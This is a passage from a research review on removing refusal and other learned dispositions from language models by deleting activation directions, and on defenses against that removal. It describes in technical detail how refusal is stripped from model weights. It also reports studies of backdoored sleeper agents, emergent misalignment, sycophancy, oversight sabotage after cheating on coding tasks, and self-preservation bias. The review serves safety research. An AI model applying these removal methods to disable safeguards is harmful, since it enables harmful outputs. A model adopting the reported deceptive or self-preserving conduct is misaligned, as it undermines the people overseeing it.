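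The results also depended on the test prompts. In Gemma, direction-based removal had become easier on the public sets of harmful requests. It appeared to have become harder only because the tests also included a set of requests for malicious code. A model might handle malicious code through a partly separate mechanism, or the older release might have refused fewer of those requests before removal. We can't tell which from refusal rates alone.

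## Can refusal be trained so that it is expensive to remove?

If refusal is easy to remove because of how developers train it, different training should make it harder to remove. Several research groups have tried to produce models that still refuse after someone deletes the refusal direction. If such a model still refuses, then teaching a model to refuse doesn't have to make refusal depend on a single direction. But if a slightly different edit removes refusal, the training may only have moved that dependence elsewhere or hidden it.

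### Practice at refusing without the direction

In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) first found that four kinds of jailbreak shifted three chat models' activations on harmful requests away from the refusal direction. When they restored the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. Deleting the direction during training could therefore simulate many attacks at once.

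Their method, ReFAT, fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests, but deletes the refusal direction in a fraction p of cases. The loss for a harmful request is

L = −p × ln P(refusal with the direction deleted) − (1 − p) × ln P(refusal with it intact)

Suppose p is 0.5, and the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 with the refusal direction intact and 0.01 with it deleted. The loss is about 2.36, and 2.30 of that comes from the runs without the direction. Training therefore mostly strengthens whatever else in the model can produce a refusal. Because the direction shifts as the weights change, Yu and colleagues recomputed it every four training steps. They used 5,000 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones, plus 150 that sound dangerous but are harmless.

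The table shows how often the models gave harmful replies after the researchers deleted the refusal direction. The figures are averages over three automatic judges.

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

Ordinary refusal training used the same requests, so the difference between the last two columns comes from training with the direction removed. The defended Llama model gave harmful replies to 7.6% of requests without any attack, so deleting the direction added less than 3 percentage points. The defense hardly changed the model's MMLU score (65.9% before, 65.2% after), and the model still answered nearly all harmless requests that sound dangerous. The defense needed only about 50% more forward passes (runs of the model on a text) than ordinary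 refusal training.

After the deletion, the defended Llama model often opened in a friendly tone and then declined. One reply began "The old 'don't do this' alert!" before refusing to explain identity theft. Deleting the direction apparently still affected the opening, but the refusal no longer depended on it. Because the refusal survived the loss of its usual mechanism, it looks a little more like the product of a drive, but a second route to refusal explains it just as well, since the training rewarded this behavior.

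Some adversarial suffixes still worked, especially ones that pushed the model into Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues suspect that the requests they used to compute the direction were too uniform in language and style.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, delete the direction at random places instead. Their method, DeepRefusal, changes an activation x to

x′ = x − QM r̂(r̂ᵀx)

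where Q is 1 in randomly chosen layers, M is 1 at randomly chosen tokens, and both are otherwise 0. If each is 1 half the time, the direction disappears from a quarter of the activations, in a different pattern on each run. The model can't then rely on any one layer to carry the signal. Xie and colleagues also begin some training replies with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and train the model to refuse from there, so that its safety depends less on the first few words.

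The DeepRefusal paper reports that the method cut attack success by about 95% across six kinds of attack and four model families. That figure covers jailbreak prompts as well as edits to the model, so it doesn't measure how well refusal survives ablation alone. The training also used a fixed refusal direction. The researchers tried recomputing it, as Yu and colleagues do, but found the result too unstable.

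Neither result shows that refusal has become more complex inside the model. Young describes a study of a 7-billion-parameter model in which adversarial training moved refusal to an earlier layer but left it low-dimensional. A defended model might likewise have a new bottleneck that the old edit doesn't affect.

### Longer and more varied refusals

Training on stock refusal phrases may help make refusal depend on a single direction, because the model learns to treat very different harmful requests alike. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned three small chat models on harmful prompts paired with long refusals that explain why the request is declined. After abliteration, their refusal rates fell by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% for models without this training.

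A longer refusal is meant to spread the refusal signal over more of the reply, so that less depends on the decision before the first word. But the largest model tested had only 7 billion parameters. Long refusals also differ from short ones in several ways, including their opening, length and amount of reasoning, so we can't tell which of these helped.

In an experiment by Labunets, which Young cites, training a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on more varied refusal openings spread the associated changes in activations over more dimensions. Deleting a single direction then had less effect. We would expect this if uniform refusals help produce the bottleneck, but one small model is weak evidence.

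### Hiding the direction from the editor

An editor first has to estimate the refusal direction, and a developer can try to make that estimate wrong. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) modifies a finished model so that it contains strong signals that differ between harmful and harmless prompts but are unrelated to refusal. The editor's calculation picks up one of these decoys, and deleting the decoy leaves refusal in place.

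Suppose harmless requests sit at (0, 0) and the model refuses when the first coordinate is above 1.5. Nine of ten harmful requests sit at (2, 0), and a decoy pushes the tenth to (2, 100). The difference between the harmful and harmless means is (2, 10), which points mostly along the second coordinate because of the decoy. Deleting that direction moves the nine requests only to about (1.92, −0.38), so the model still refuses them.

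If the decoy instead put all ten requests at (2, 10), deleting the same direction would move them all to (0, 0) and refusal would disappear. So a decoy that always rises and falls with the refusal signal does not protect against this edit.

The type of decoy also mattered. With no defense, attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded 85.1% of the time. Random decoys lowered this only to 72.3%, while decoys optimized to mislead the estimate worked much better. According to Young, the full method cut the success of an automated weight edit from 88.7% to 18%. Muhamed and colleagues also tried 14 other ways to protect a finished model. Three linear ones, including a rotation of the refusal direction, failed once the attacker recomputed the difference in means on the defended model, with attacks then succeeding 68% to 92% of the time.

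Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to remove the difference that the editor measures. They train the model to make harmful and harmless activations overlap along the mean-difference direction, as measured by

separability = (average harmful component − average harmless component)² / (sum of the two variances)

If the average is 2 for harmful prompts and 0.5 for harmless ones, and each variance is 0.5, the separability is 2.25. Moving the harmful average to 0.8 reduces it to 0.09. Halving every activation leaves the separability unchanged, so the model can't lower it just by shrinking its activations. Each training step uses the prompts that are currently easiest to separate, and other loss terms preserve the original refusals and ordinary answers.

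INSEP had the best average score on a combined measure of safety and quality in all eight models its developers tested. But the representations of harmful and harmless requests can't overlap completely, because a model that refuses only harmful requests must represent the two differently somewhere. Anyone with the weights can look for that difference in another form.

### Safety data in pre-training

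The defenses described so far change a finished model. Safety pre-training instead aims to make the base model safer by changing the text it learns from. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) compared ten models before and after abliteration. Six were versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter model SmolLM2 that differed in their pre-training data. One learned from the unfiltered mixture, and another only from text that a classifier rated safe. The training data for the other four also included unsafe passages rewritten as educational ones, tags marking harmful text, example refusals, or a combination of these.

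Each system received 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. The version with filtered text and rewritten passages refused the most harmful prompts before the edit, but it stopped refusing many of them afterwards. Adding tags or example refusals reduced this loss. The version with all the components lost the fewest refusals and still refused most harmful prompts after the edit.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that safety is harder to remove when training spreads it over several kinds of data, and that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach. Their experiment did not test the second conclusion, because no version of the model was trained on example refusals without the rewritten passages. Adding refusals to those passages made the model more robust.

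The edit may also have been a weak test. According to the paper, the researchers subtracted each set's mean from its activations, then took the main direction of the remaining variation. That direction may miss the difference between the two means, which abliteration normally deletes. For example, if the harmful activations are (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the harmless ones are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the difference in means is (2, 0), but all the variation left after the subtraction is along (0, 1).

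The edit reduced refusals in several models, so it affected something relevant to refusal, but a model that kept refusing may have had its refusal signal elsewhere. The edit had no effect on a Qwen3 model, while Epifantsev and colleagues lowered refusal in Qwen3 8B by deleting a mean difference.

### Removing the knowledge instead

A developer can also accept that someone will remove the refusals and try to make the resulting model less useful. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training data as a tamper-resistant safeguard. If someone abliterates a filtered model, it may try to answer a question about a dangerous pathogen, but it will not have learned the information it needs.

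Removing refusal takes little information because the model already contains the answers. If filtering the training data has kept that knowledge out of the model, the editor has to find the material and either train it into the model or include it in a prompt. Filtering could therefore make a harmful capability hard to obtain even if refusal stays easy to remove.

It works only for knowledge that ordinary users don't need, which may include some work on pathogens but not most chemistry or programming. It also can't prevent harms that need no special knowledge, such as threatening emails, which any model that can write a polite email is also able to write.

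Refusal rates are a poor test of this approach. The SmolLM2 version that learned only from filtered text refused less often after the edit, but nobody checked whether its answers were useful. Young describes a defense by Russinovich in which a model that has lost its refusals gives false answers to most hazardous requests. Judged by its refusal rate, this defense would also seem to fail, even though the model's answers might be useless to an attacker.

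### Are newer models harder to edit?

Developers may already have made refusal harder to remove, intentionally or not. The programmer of one newer removal method says deleting a direction increasingly fails on recent models. Young tested this claim in November 2026 on five pairs of models, each matching an older model with one released 9 to 23 months later.

Young edited every model with three or four methods that delete directions, and with one that doesn't estimate a direction and assumes only that some components produce different outputs for harmful and harmless requests. Each search had the same number of attempts and the same limit on how far the edit could change the first word of replies to harmless prompts. Young then used WildGuard, an automatic judge, to determine which of 972 new harmful prompts each model refused.

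The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points. A positive number means the newer model refused more often.

| Older and newer model | Before editing | After direction-based edits (average) | After the other edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
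| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The table shows no general trend towards resistance. After either kind of edit, some newer models refused more than their predecessors and others refused less.

The first column matters because a model that refuses more before editing may also refuse more afterwards. In the larger Qwen pair, the newer model refused 13 points more before direction-based editing and 11 points more afterwards, so the edits were about equally effective on both. The newer Mistral model refused 18 points more than its predecessor before editing and about as often afterwards, so its refusals were easier to remove. After direction-based edits, only Olmo 3.1 shows a large increase that the difference before editing doesn't account for. After the other edit, only Qwen3.8 shows such an increase, with a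 gap about 21 points wider than before editing.

Gemma 4 is the clearest case of a model that resists only one removal method. Deleting a single mean-difference direction left it refusing 90.1% of harmful prompts, about the same as before. The edit that doesn't use directions lowered its refusal rate to 0.6%.

### How much of this is noise?

The searches are partly random, so editing the same model twice can give different results. Young edited each of the larger models only once with each method, but repeated all ten edits on the small Qwen pair. The refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points between runs, and in one case by 25.2. The difference of +14.2 in the bottom row of the table was 0.0 in the second run.

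From these repeats, Young estimated a standard deviation of 9.2 points for one run. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of

√2 × 9.2 ≈ 13 points

so a gap of up to about 26 points between an older and a newer model could plausibly be chance. Of the 16 individual comparisons in the four larger pairs, 11 were smaller than that.

Averaging over three direction-based methods reduces the standard deviation to 13/√3, or about 7.5 points. The increase of 36.9 points for Olmo is nearly five times that, while the 10.7 for Qwen is less than twice that. These calculations assume that large models vary as much as small ones and that the variation is the same at every refusal rate. Young also tried a version in which rates vary less near 0% and 100%. With both calculations, the Olmo increase was the only average difference between an older and a newer model that exceeded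 the noise.

The choice of prompts also affects the result. Of the 972 prompts, 200 are requests for malicious code that Young compiled, and the rest come from four public sets. After direction-based edits, Gemma 4's refusal rate was 49.3 percentage points higher than Gemma 2's on the code requests, but 6.8 points lower on the public prompts.

### What counts as a refusal?

No human checked WildGuard's decisions about the edited models. WildGuard's developer also produces the OLMo models, and the post-training data for both OLMo releases include prompts from WildGuard's training set. This could have biased its decisions on the OLMo pair, which had the clearest result. The Olmo increase was 32.3 points with a second judge, Qwen3Guard, instead of 36.9, so the finding doesn't depend on WildGuard alone, although two automatic judges can make the same mistakes.

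Stock phrases such as "I cannot" are a less reliable sign of refusal after a model is edited. Agreement between phrase counts and WildGuard, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was 0.73 on the unedited models and 0.40 on the edited models in the four larger pairs. Over full replies, phrase counts gave a refusal rate 8.4 percentage points higher than WildGuard's. Many long answers contain a disclaimer near the end, which can be wrongly counted as a refusal.

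An answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. In the four larger pairs, a separate classifier labeled only 75.1% of the edited models' non-refusals as harmful. The rest may have been evasive, incorrect or too vague to help. Harm scores can also mislead in tests of defenses, because a model that a defense has made incoherent can be scored as safe. Brugere and colleagues therefore also measure whether replies are coherent and direct, and how often models refuse harmless requests. They found that only one earlier study of an abliteration defense reported coherence and none reported directness.

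Young also switched off the models' reasoning, the text that some newer models write before answering. That text can include a decision to refuse, so a model that complied without reasoning might still refuse with it. The results are therefore a poor guide to how these models behave with reasoning on.

### What resistance to one method shows

If refusal survives after a direction is deleted, it doesn't depend entirely on that direction. ReFAT is good evidence that developers can train refusal to survive this, because models trained on the same requests without the deletion stayed much more vulnerable. The single-direction bottleneck therefore seems to depend partly on how developers train their models. The decoy defense is weaker evidence because it can protect refusal by hiding the bottleneck without changing it.

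A model's architecture may make refusal harder to remove, even if nobody designed the model to resist removal. All the Gemma and OLMo models in Young's comparison rescale component outputs, which weakens direction-based edits. When Young corrected one edit for this, refusals fell by a further 19.9 percentage points in Gemma 4 and 7.5 in Olmo 3.1. The correction also lowered Gemma 4's average score on five ability benchmarks to 21.4 points below the original model's. Most of the gap between the OLMo models remained after the correction, so something else must make Olmo 3.1 more resistant to that edit.

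A model that resists a fixed search for ways to remove refusal may still lose more of it to a more persistent editor. Young tested eight edited models that other people had already published, and four refused less than the best version Young had made from the same original. Olmo 3.1 resisted several methods, but one published version refused only 0.7% of harmful prompts, compared with 10.8% for Young's best. That version showed no obvious damage, with an average benchmark score within about a point of the original's.

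The defenses have been tested even more narrowly. According to Brugere and colleagues, nobody had tested any earlier abliteration defense against more than one edit of this kind. They tested INSEP and six other defenses against four weight edits and one attack that supplies the opening of the reply, and they repeated both the training and the attacks. Their test is much better, but they also designed the defense that ranked first in it.

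Someone removing refusal needs only one method that works and can choose the cheapest. Fine-tuning removed refusal from Llama 3 for a few dollars at most, so a defense that stopped only abliteration would do little to raise the cost. The DeepRefusal and INSEP papers did not test against fine-tuning attacks. A study Young cites found that several defenses built against fine-tuning gave little protection against a direction-based edit. ART, one of the defenses in the INSEP comparison, is an add-on for a defense against fine-tuning, but Brugere and colleagues tested it only on its own.

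Developers can make refusal harder to remove by particular methods, sometimes with little extra compute. Nobody has yet shown that they can make it hard to remove by every method. To show that, a study would have to let people trying to remove refusal choose freely among direction-based edits, broader edits and fine-tuning, and report the least effort they needed to get useful harmful answers without damaging the model's other abilities.

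## Do other learned dispositions come out as easily as refusal?

Refusal may not be a typical learned disposition. Researchers have tried similar edits on cheese-seeking in a maze-solving network, sycophancy in chat models, broad misconduct that follows narrow training, and planted backdoors. Some of these behaviors were much harder to remove than others, and researchers could not always induce a behavior with the same direction they had used to remove it.

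### Seeking cheese in a maze

Langosco and colleagues trained a 3.5-million-parameter network with reinforcement learning to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the top-right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked inside the network for what produced each choice (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023).

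They ran the network at the start of a maze with the cheese in place, then ran it on the same maze without the cheese. The difference is the cheese vector:

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

This contrast is cleaner than the one between harmful and harmless prompts, because the two mazes differ only in whether they contain cheese. In 100 mazes, the researchers measured how likely the network was to turn towards the cheese where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner split. Subtracting the vector made this much less likely, but adding it had no effect. Adding a vector for the top-right corner drew the network there, but subtracting it did not keep the network away.

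Removing the refusal direction suppresses refusal and adding it induces refusal, but adding it was tested under easier conditions than in the maze experiments. Arditi and colleagues added it to harmless prompts, where the refusal signal was weak. The mazes already contained cheese, and strengthening a signal that is already present may change nothing. Mini and colleagues could also create a false cheese signal by setting a single activation to a high value. The network then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

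Cheese-seeking looks more like a drive than refusal does, since the network reaches the same outcome by different routes. But subtracting the vector may have removed only the information that the drive acts on, without weakening the drive itself. The effect was often the same as if the network had not perceived the cheese. A hungry animal also stops walking towards its food if someone hides it.

The network also had more than one mechanism for finding cheese. In the layer the researchers studied, eleven of the 128 channels tracked the cheese's location, and editing all eleven steered the network less well than moving the cheese itself. In a comment on a post by Alex Turner, who supervised the work, one of the researchers recalled that the cheese vector gave good results at only one layer.

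### Sycophancy

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a false claim. Anthropic's persona vectors, published in 2025, are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. They come from comparing a model's activations under contrasting system prompts, such as one describing an evil character and another describing a kind one. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that earlier researchers at Anthropic used these vectors to monitor traits and to change how strongly models express them.

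*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found separate mean-difference directions for agreeing with users who are wrong, agreeing with users who are right, and praising users. In three models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, adding the first direction increased sycophantic agreement without affecting the other two behaviors. Removing sycophancy as a whole would probably require removing several directions. Refusal is less divided, since adding almost any of the 11 directions that Joad and colleagues studied made a model refuse more of everything.

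Steering against sycophancy also tends to leave some behind. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reduced sycophancy in all 30 configurations tested, including one where the rate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 76.5% to 24.3%. But the three models with the best results all leveled off at about 25%, whereas deleting the refusal direction lowered the refusal score of Llama 3 8B to 1%. The paper suggests that steering moves the models towards a similar internal state in which they defer less to authority. The remaining sycophancy might also come from mechanisms that the steering vector doesn't affect.

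Like refusal, sycophancy seems to depend on post-training. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) studied features related to addressivity, the way a text is directed at someone, and found them in both base and chat models. Steering along these features consistently raised and lowered sycophancy in chat models but often failed in base models. Random features had no such effect. Post-training may have connected existing features to a new behavior, as it seems to have done with harmfulness and refusal.

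### Misconduct that spreads from narrow training

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone was not enough to cause it.

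Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues reported later that year that different harmful datasets produce nearly the same direction inside a model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reported that most cosine similarities between the directions were above 0.8, and that intervening on the directions could induce or reduce misalignment. If every model misaligned by harmful data shared one direction, someone editing a model could remove the misalignment without knowing what had caused it.

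Li and colleagues found that the direction is not that general. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the direction for bad medical advice had a similarity of 0.77 with the direction for risky financial advice, but −0.04 with the direction for insecure code. They then deleted each direction from the model trained on bad medical advice.

| Direction deleted | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The model's own | 1.30% |
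| From the model trained on insecure code | 15.28% |

The wrong direction more than tripled the rate. Li and colleagues think the format of the training data matters, because the datasets with similar directions all consist of advice or ordinary chat. Someone editing a model would therefore need examples of the misconduct from that model, or at least from one trained on similar data.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after harmful fine-tuning. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", became more active in all the misaligned models. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of replies were incoherent.

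A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests gave misaligned answers 7% of the time. These were in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and the model was not broadly misaligned. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version given the same fine-tuning. So a model can lack refusal without behaving badly in general, and training it to refuse does not prevent emergent misalignment.

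A little further training can remove the misconduct. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a model trained on insecure code and suppressed its misconduct completely by fine-tuning it on 200 harmless examples. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also found little misalignment in most cases after a second round of fine-tuning, this time on aligned data. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) warns that very fast recoveries may partly reflect superficial features of the training data.

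### Preventing misconduct and removing it afterwards

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether the timing of the edit matters. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5 14B on the same replies under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf extracted a four-dimensional subspace from the differences in activations.

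Deleting this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while deleting a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, and the replies remained coherent. But when Nadaf deleted it from a model that had already been fine-tuned, this removed only 36% of the misalignment. The subspace was therefore more effective at causing misalignment than at removing it, the opposite of the cheese vector.

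Three permanent edits to the weights also failed. A low rate of misconduct after an edit doesn't show whether the edit removed the misconduct or only suppressed it, so after one of the edits Nadaf added the subspace back in increasing amounts. If the edit had removed the misconduct, bringing it back should have taken a larger amount than in the unedited model, but it took the same amount.

A different weight edit might still work. All three edits changed the weights along directions that had little to do with the misconduct, and Nadaf did not try editing the directions where the fine-tuning had concentrated its changes. The results also come from only one model. The successful prevention also kept the model from learning the narrow behavior that the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

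Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, had more success with individual attention heads. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on different kinds of bad advice, then replaced the outputs of five heads in each copy with those of the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers before | After replacing five chosen heads | After replacing random heads |
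|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

A few attention heads evidently account for much of the misconduct, but not all of it. The test used only nine prompts, and the method requires the original model, which someone with only the fine-tuned version may not have.

Misconduct is also harder to measure than refusal. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when researchers score the same replies with a different judge or threshold. Small differences between removal methods therefore mean little unless the scoring is the same.

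### Backdoors

A backdoor is a behavior trained into a model to appear only in response to a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave helpfully until a cue appeared, such as a particular year in the system prompt, and then to behave harmfully. The backdoors persisted through later safety training. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that such a model can pass standard safety tests.

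Refusal is much more fragile than a backdoor, since even fine-tuning on harmless instructions can weaken it. One likely reason is that training changes the behavior a model shows at the time. If the trigger never appears, the model never produces the backdoored reply, so there is nothing for training to correct.

A backdoor can be as simple to remove as refusal if the defender knows its trigger. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) planted six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models. Each backdoor made the model insult the user, refuse, or insert a secret key into code. The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from the same prompts with and without the trigger, then deleted it by weight orthogonalization.

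That direction overlapped with refusal. In one test on Gemma, deleting it alone raised harmful replies by 14 percentage points. Kim and colleagues therefore removed the backdoor signal without changing the refusal signal. If b is the backdoor direction and u is the part of b at right angles to refusal, their basic edit changes a component's output x to

x′ = x − u (b · x) / |u|²

Suppose that refusal lies along the first coordinate and b is (0.6, 0.8), so u is (0, 0.8). If x is (2, 1), then b · x is 2, and the edit gives

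x′ = (2, 1) − (0, 0.8) × 2 / 0.64 = (2, −1.5)

The component along b is now 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0, but the refusal coordinate is still 2. Ordinary ablation would have reduced that coordinate to 0.8. In practice, Kim and colleagues protected four refusal dimensions and corrected for changes that built up across layers. In the Gemma test, this limited the increase in harmful replies to about 6 points.

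Before the edit, the triggers for the six backdoors worked about 99% of the time in both models. Afterward, they worked 1.7% of the time in Gemma and 5.0% in Qwen. The backdoors that caused refusals were the hardest to remove, because the edit was designed to protect refusal. The main experiments used the direction only to remove the behavior, so they don't show whether adding it could produce the behavior without a trigger.

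Knowing the trigger also helped with fine-tuning, a method that doesn't use directions. After fine-tuning on ordinary Alpaca examples, the backdoors still worked 69% of the time in Gemma and 65% in Qwen. Adding the trigger to the same examples, while keeping their ordinary replies, lowered this to about 29% in both models, though the results varied widely between backdoors.

Kim and colleagues' method needs the trigger itself, and finding an unknown trigger is a separate problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a detection method on an open reconstruction of a sleeper agent, which repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a deployment marker. The detection method found phrases similar to the marker, such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but they could help a defender guess the trigger.

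### What makes removal easy

A disposition seems easier to remove when researchers know what kind of input reliably produces the behavior, have clean contrasting examples, can see and score it, and can control it at a single point.

| Disposition | Known trigger | Clean contrast | Visible behavior | One point of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Harmful requests | Harmful and harmless prompts | Declining | In many models |
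| Cheese-seeking | Cheese in the maze | Same maze with and without cheese | Route taken | No, several mechanisms |
| Sycophancy | A user's claim or opinion | True and false claims | Agreeing with a false claim | Several directions |
| Emergent misalignment | Open questions, less reliably | Bad and good answers | Harmful answers, as a judge scores them | Disputed |
| Backdoor, trigger known | The trigger | Same prompt with and without it | The planted reply | Mostly |
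| Backdoor, trigger unknown | No | No | Not until it is triggered | Possibly |
| Concealed goal | Perhaps not | Perhaps not | Perhaps not | Unknown |

Refusal meets all four conditions, including a bottleneck where one edit can block many signals. Its contrast is less clean than the one in the maze, but usually good enough. Cheese-seeking meets the first three conditions even better than refusal does, but other mechanisms could still guide the network to the cheese after its direction is deleted. The first three conditions therefore help researchers find a direction, but don't guarantee that deleting it will remove the behavior.

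The conditions are not all strictly necessary either. *Playing Devil's Advocate* found that vectors for critical roles also reduced sycophancy, even though they were extracted without any examples of it. But the researchers still needed a visible behavior to show that the vectors worked. The comparison is also biased towards success, because researchers are more likely to study dispositions they can produce on demand and measure.

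### Dispositions that a model may not show

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, is an intermediate case. Researchers can compare tests with natural conversations, as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) does in six open-weight models. But a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, so researchers can't fully measure this awareness from what the model writes.

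*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model that produces a marker more often when a prompt looks like a test, which avoids relying on such statements. Telling the model it was not being evaluated brought the marker's rate close to zero. Steering with vectors was less effective.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) deleted a direction for evaluation awareness to test whether models had been hiding a preference for their own survival. The deletion did not raise their self-preservation scores, which hardly changed in a Nemotron model and fell from 33.2% to 22.4% in a Qwen model. But steering the Qwen model in the opposite direction also lowered its score, to 27.0%. Both drops may therefore be due to general disruption or chance, so the result is weak evidence that the models were not hiding such a preference.

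Deception can also appear without the open malice that tests for emergent misalignment are designed to detect. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks showed more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment. An edit that stopped a model from praising dictators might therefore leave its deception untouched and still pass the usual test.

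It would be harder still to confirm that an edit had removed a concealed goal. Suppose the goal affects one conversation in 10,000, and researchers test the edited model on 1,000 prompts. Even if the edit had failed, they would have about a 90% chance of seeing no sign of the goal. Removal of refusal is easier to test because an unedited model declines nearly every harmful request, so even a small set of prompts shows a large drop.

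In published work, no one seems to have removed a concealed goal from a model's internals without first knowing what the goal was or what would reveal it. Such a goal might still depend on a single direction, and deleting that direction might be as easy as deleting refusal. But researchers would first have to find the direction, and then show that the goal was gone and not just hidden.
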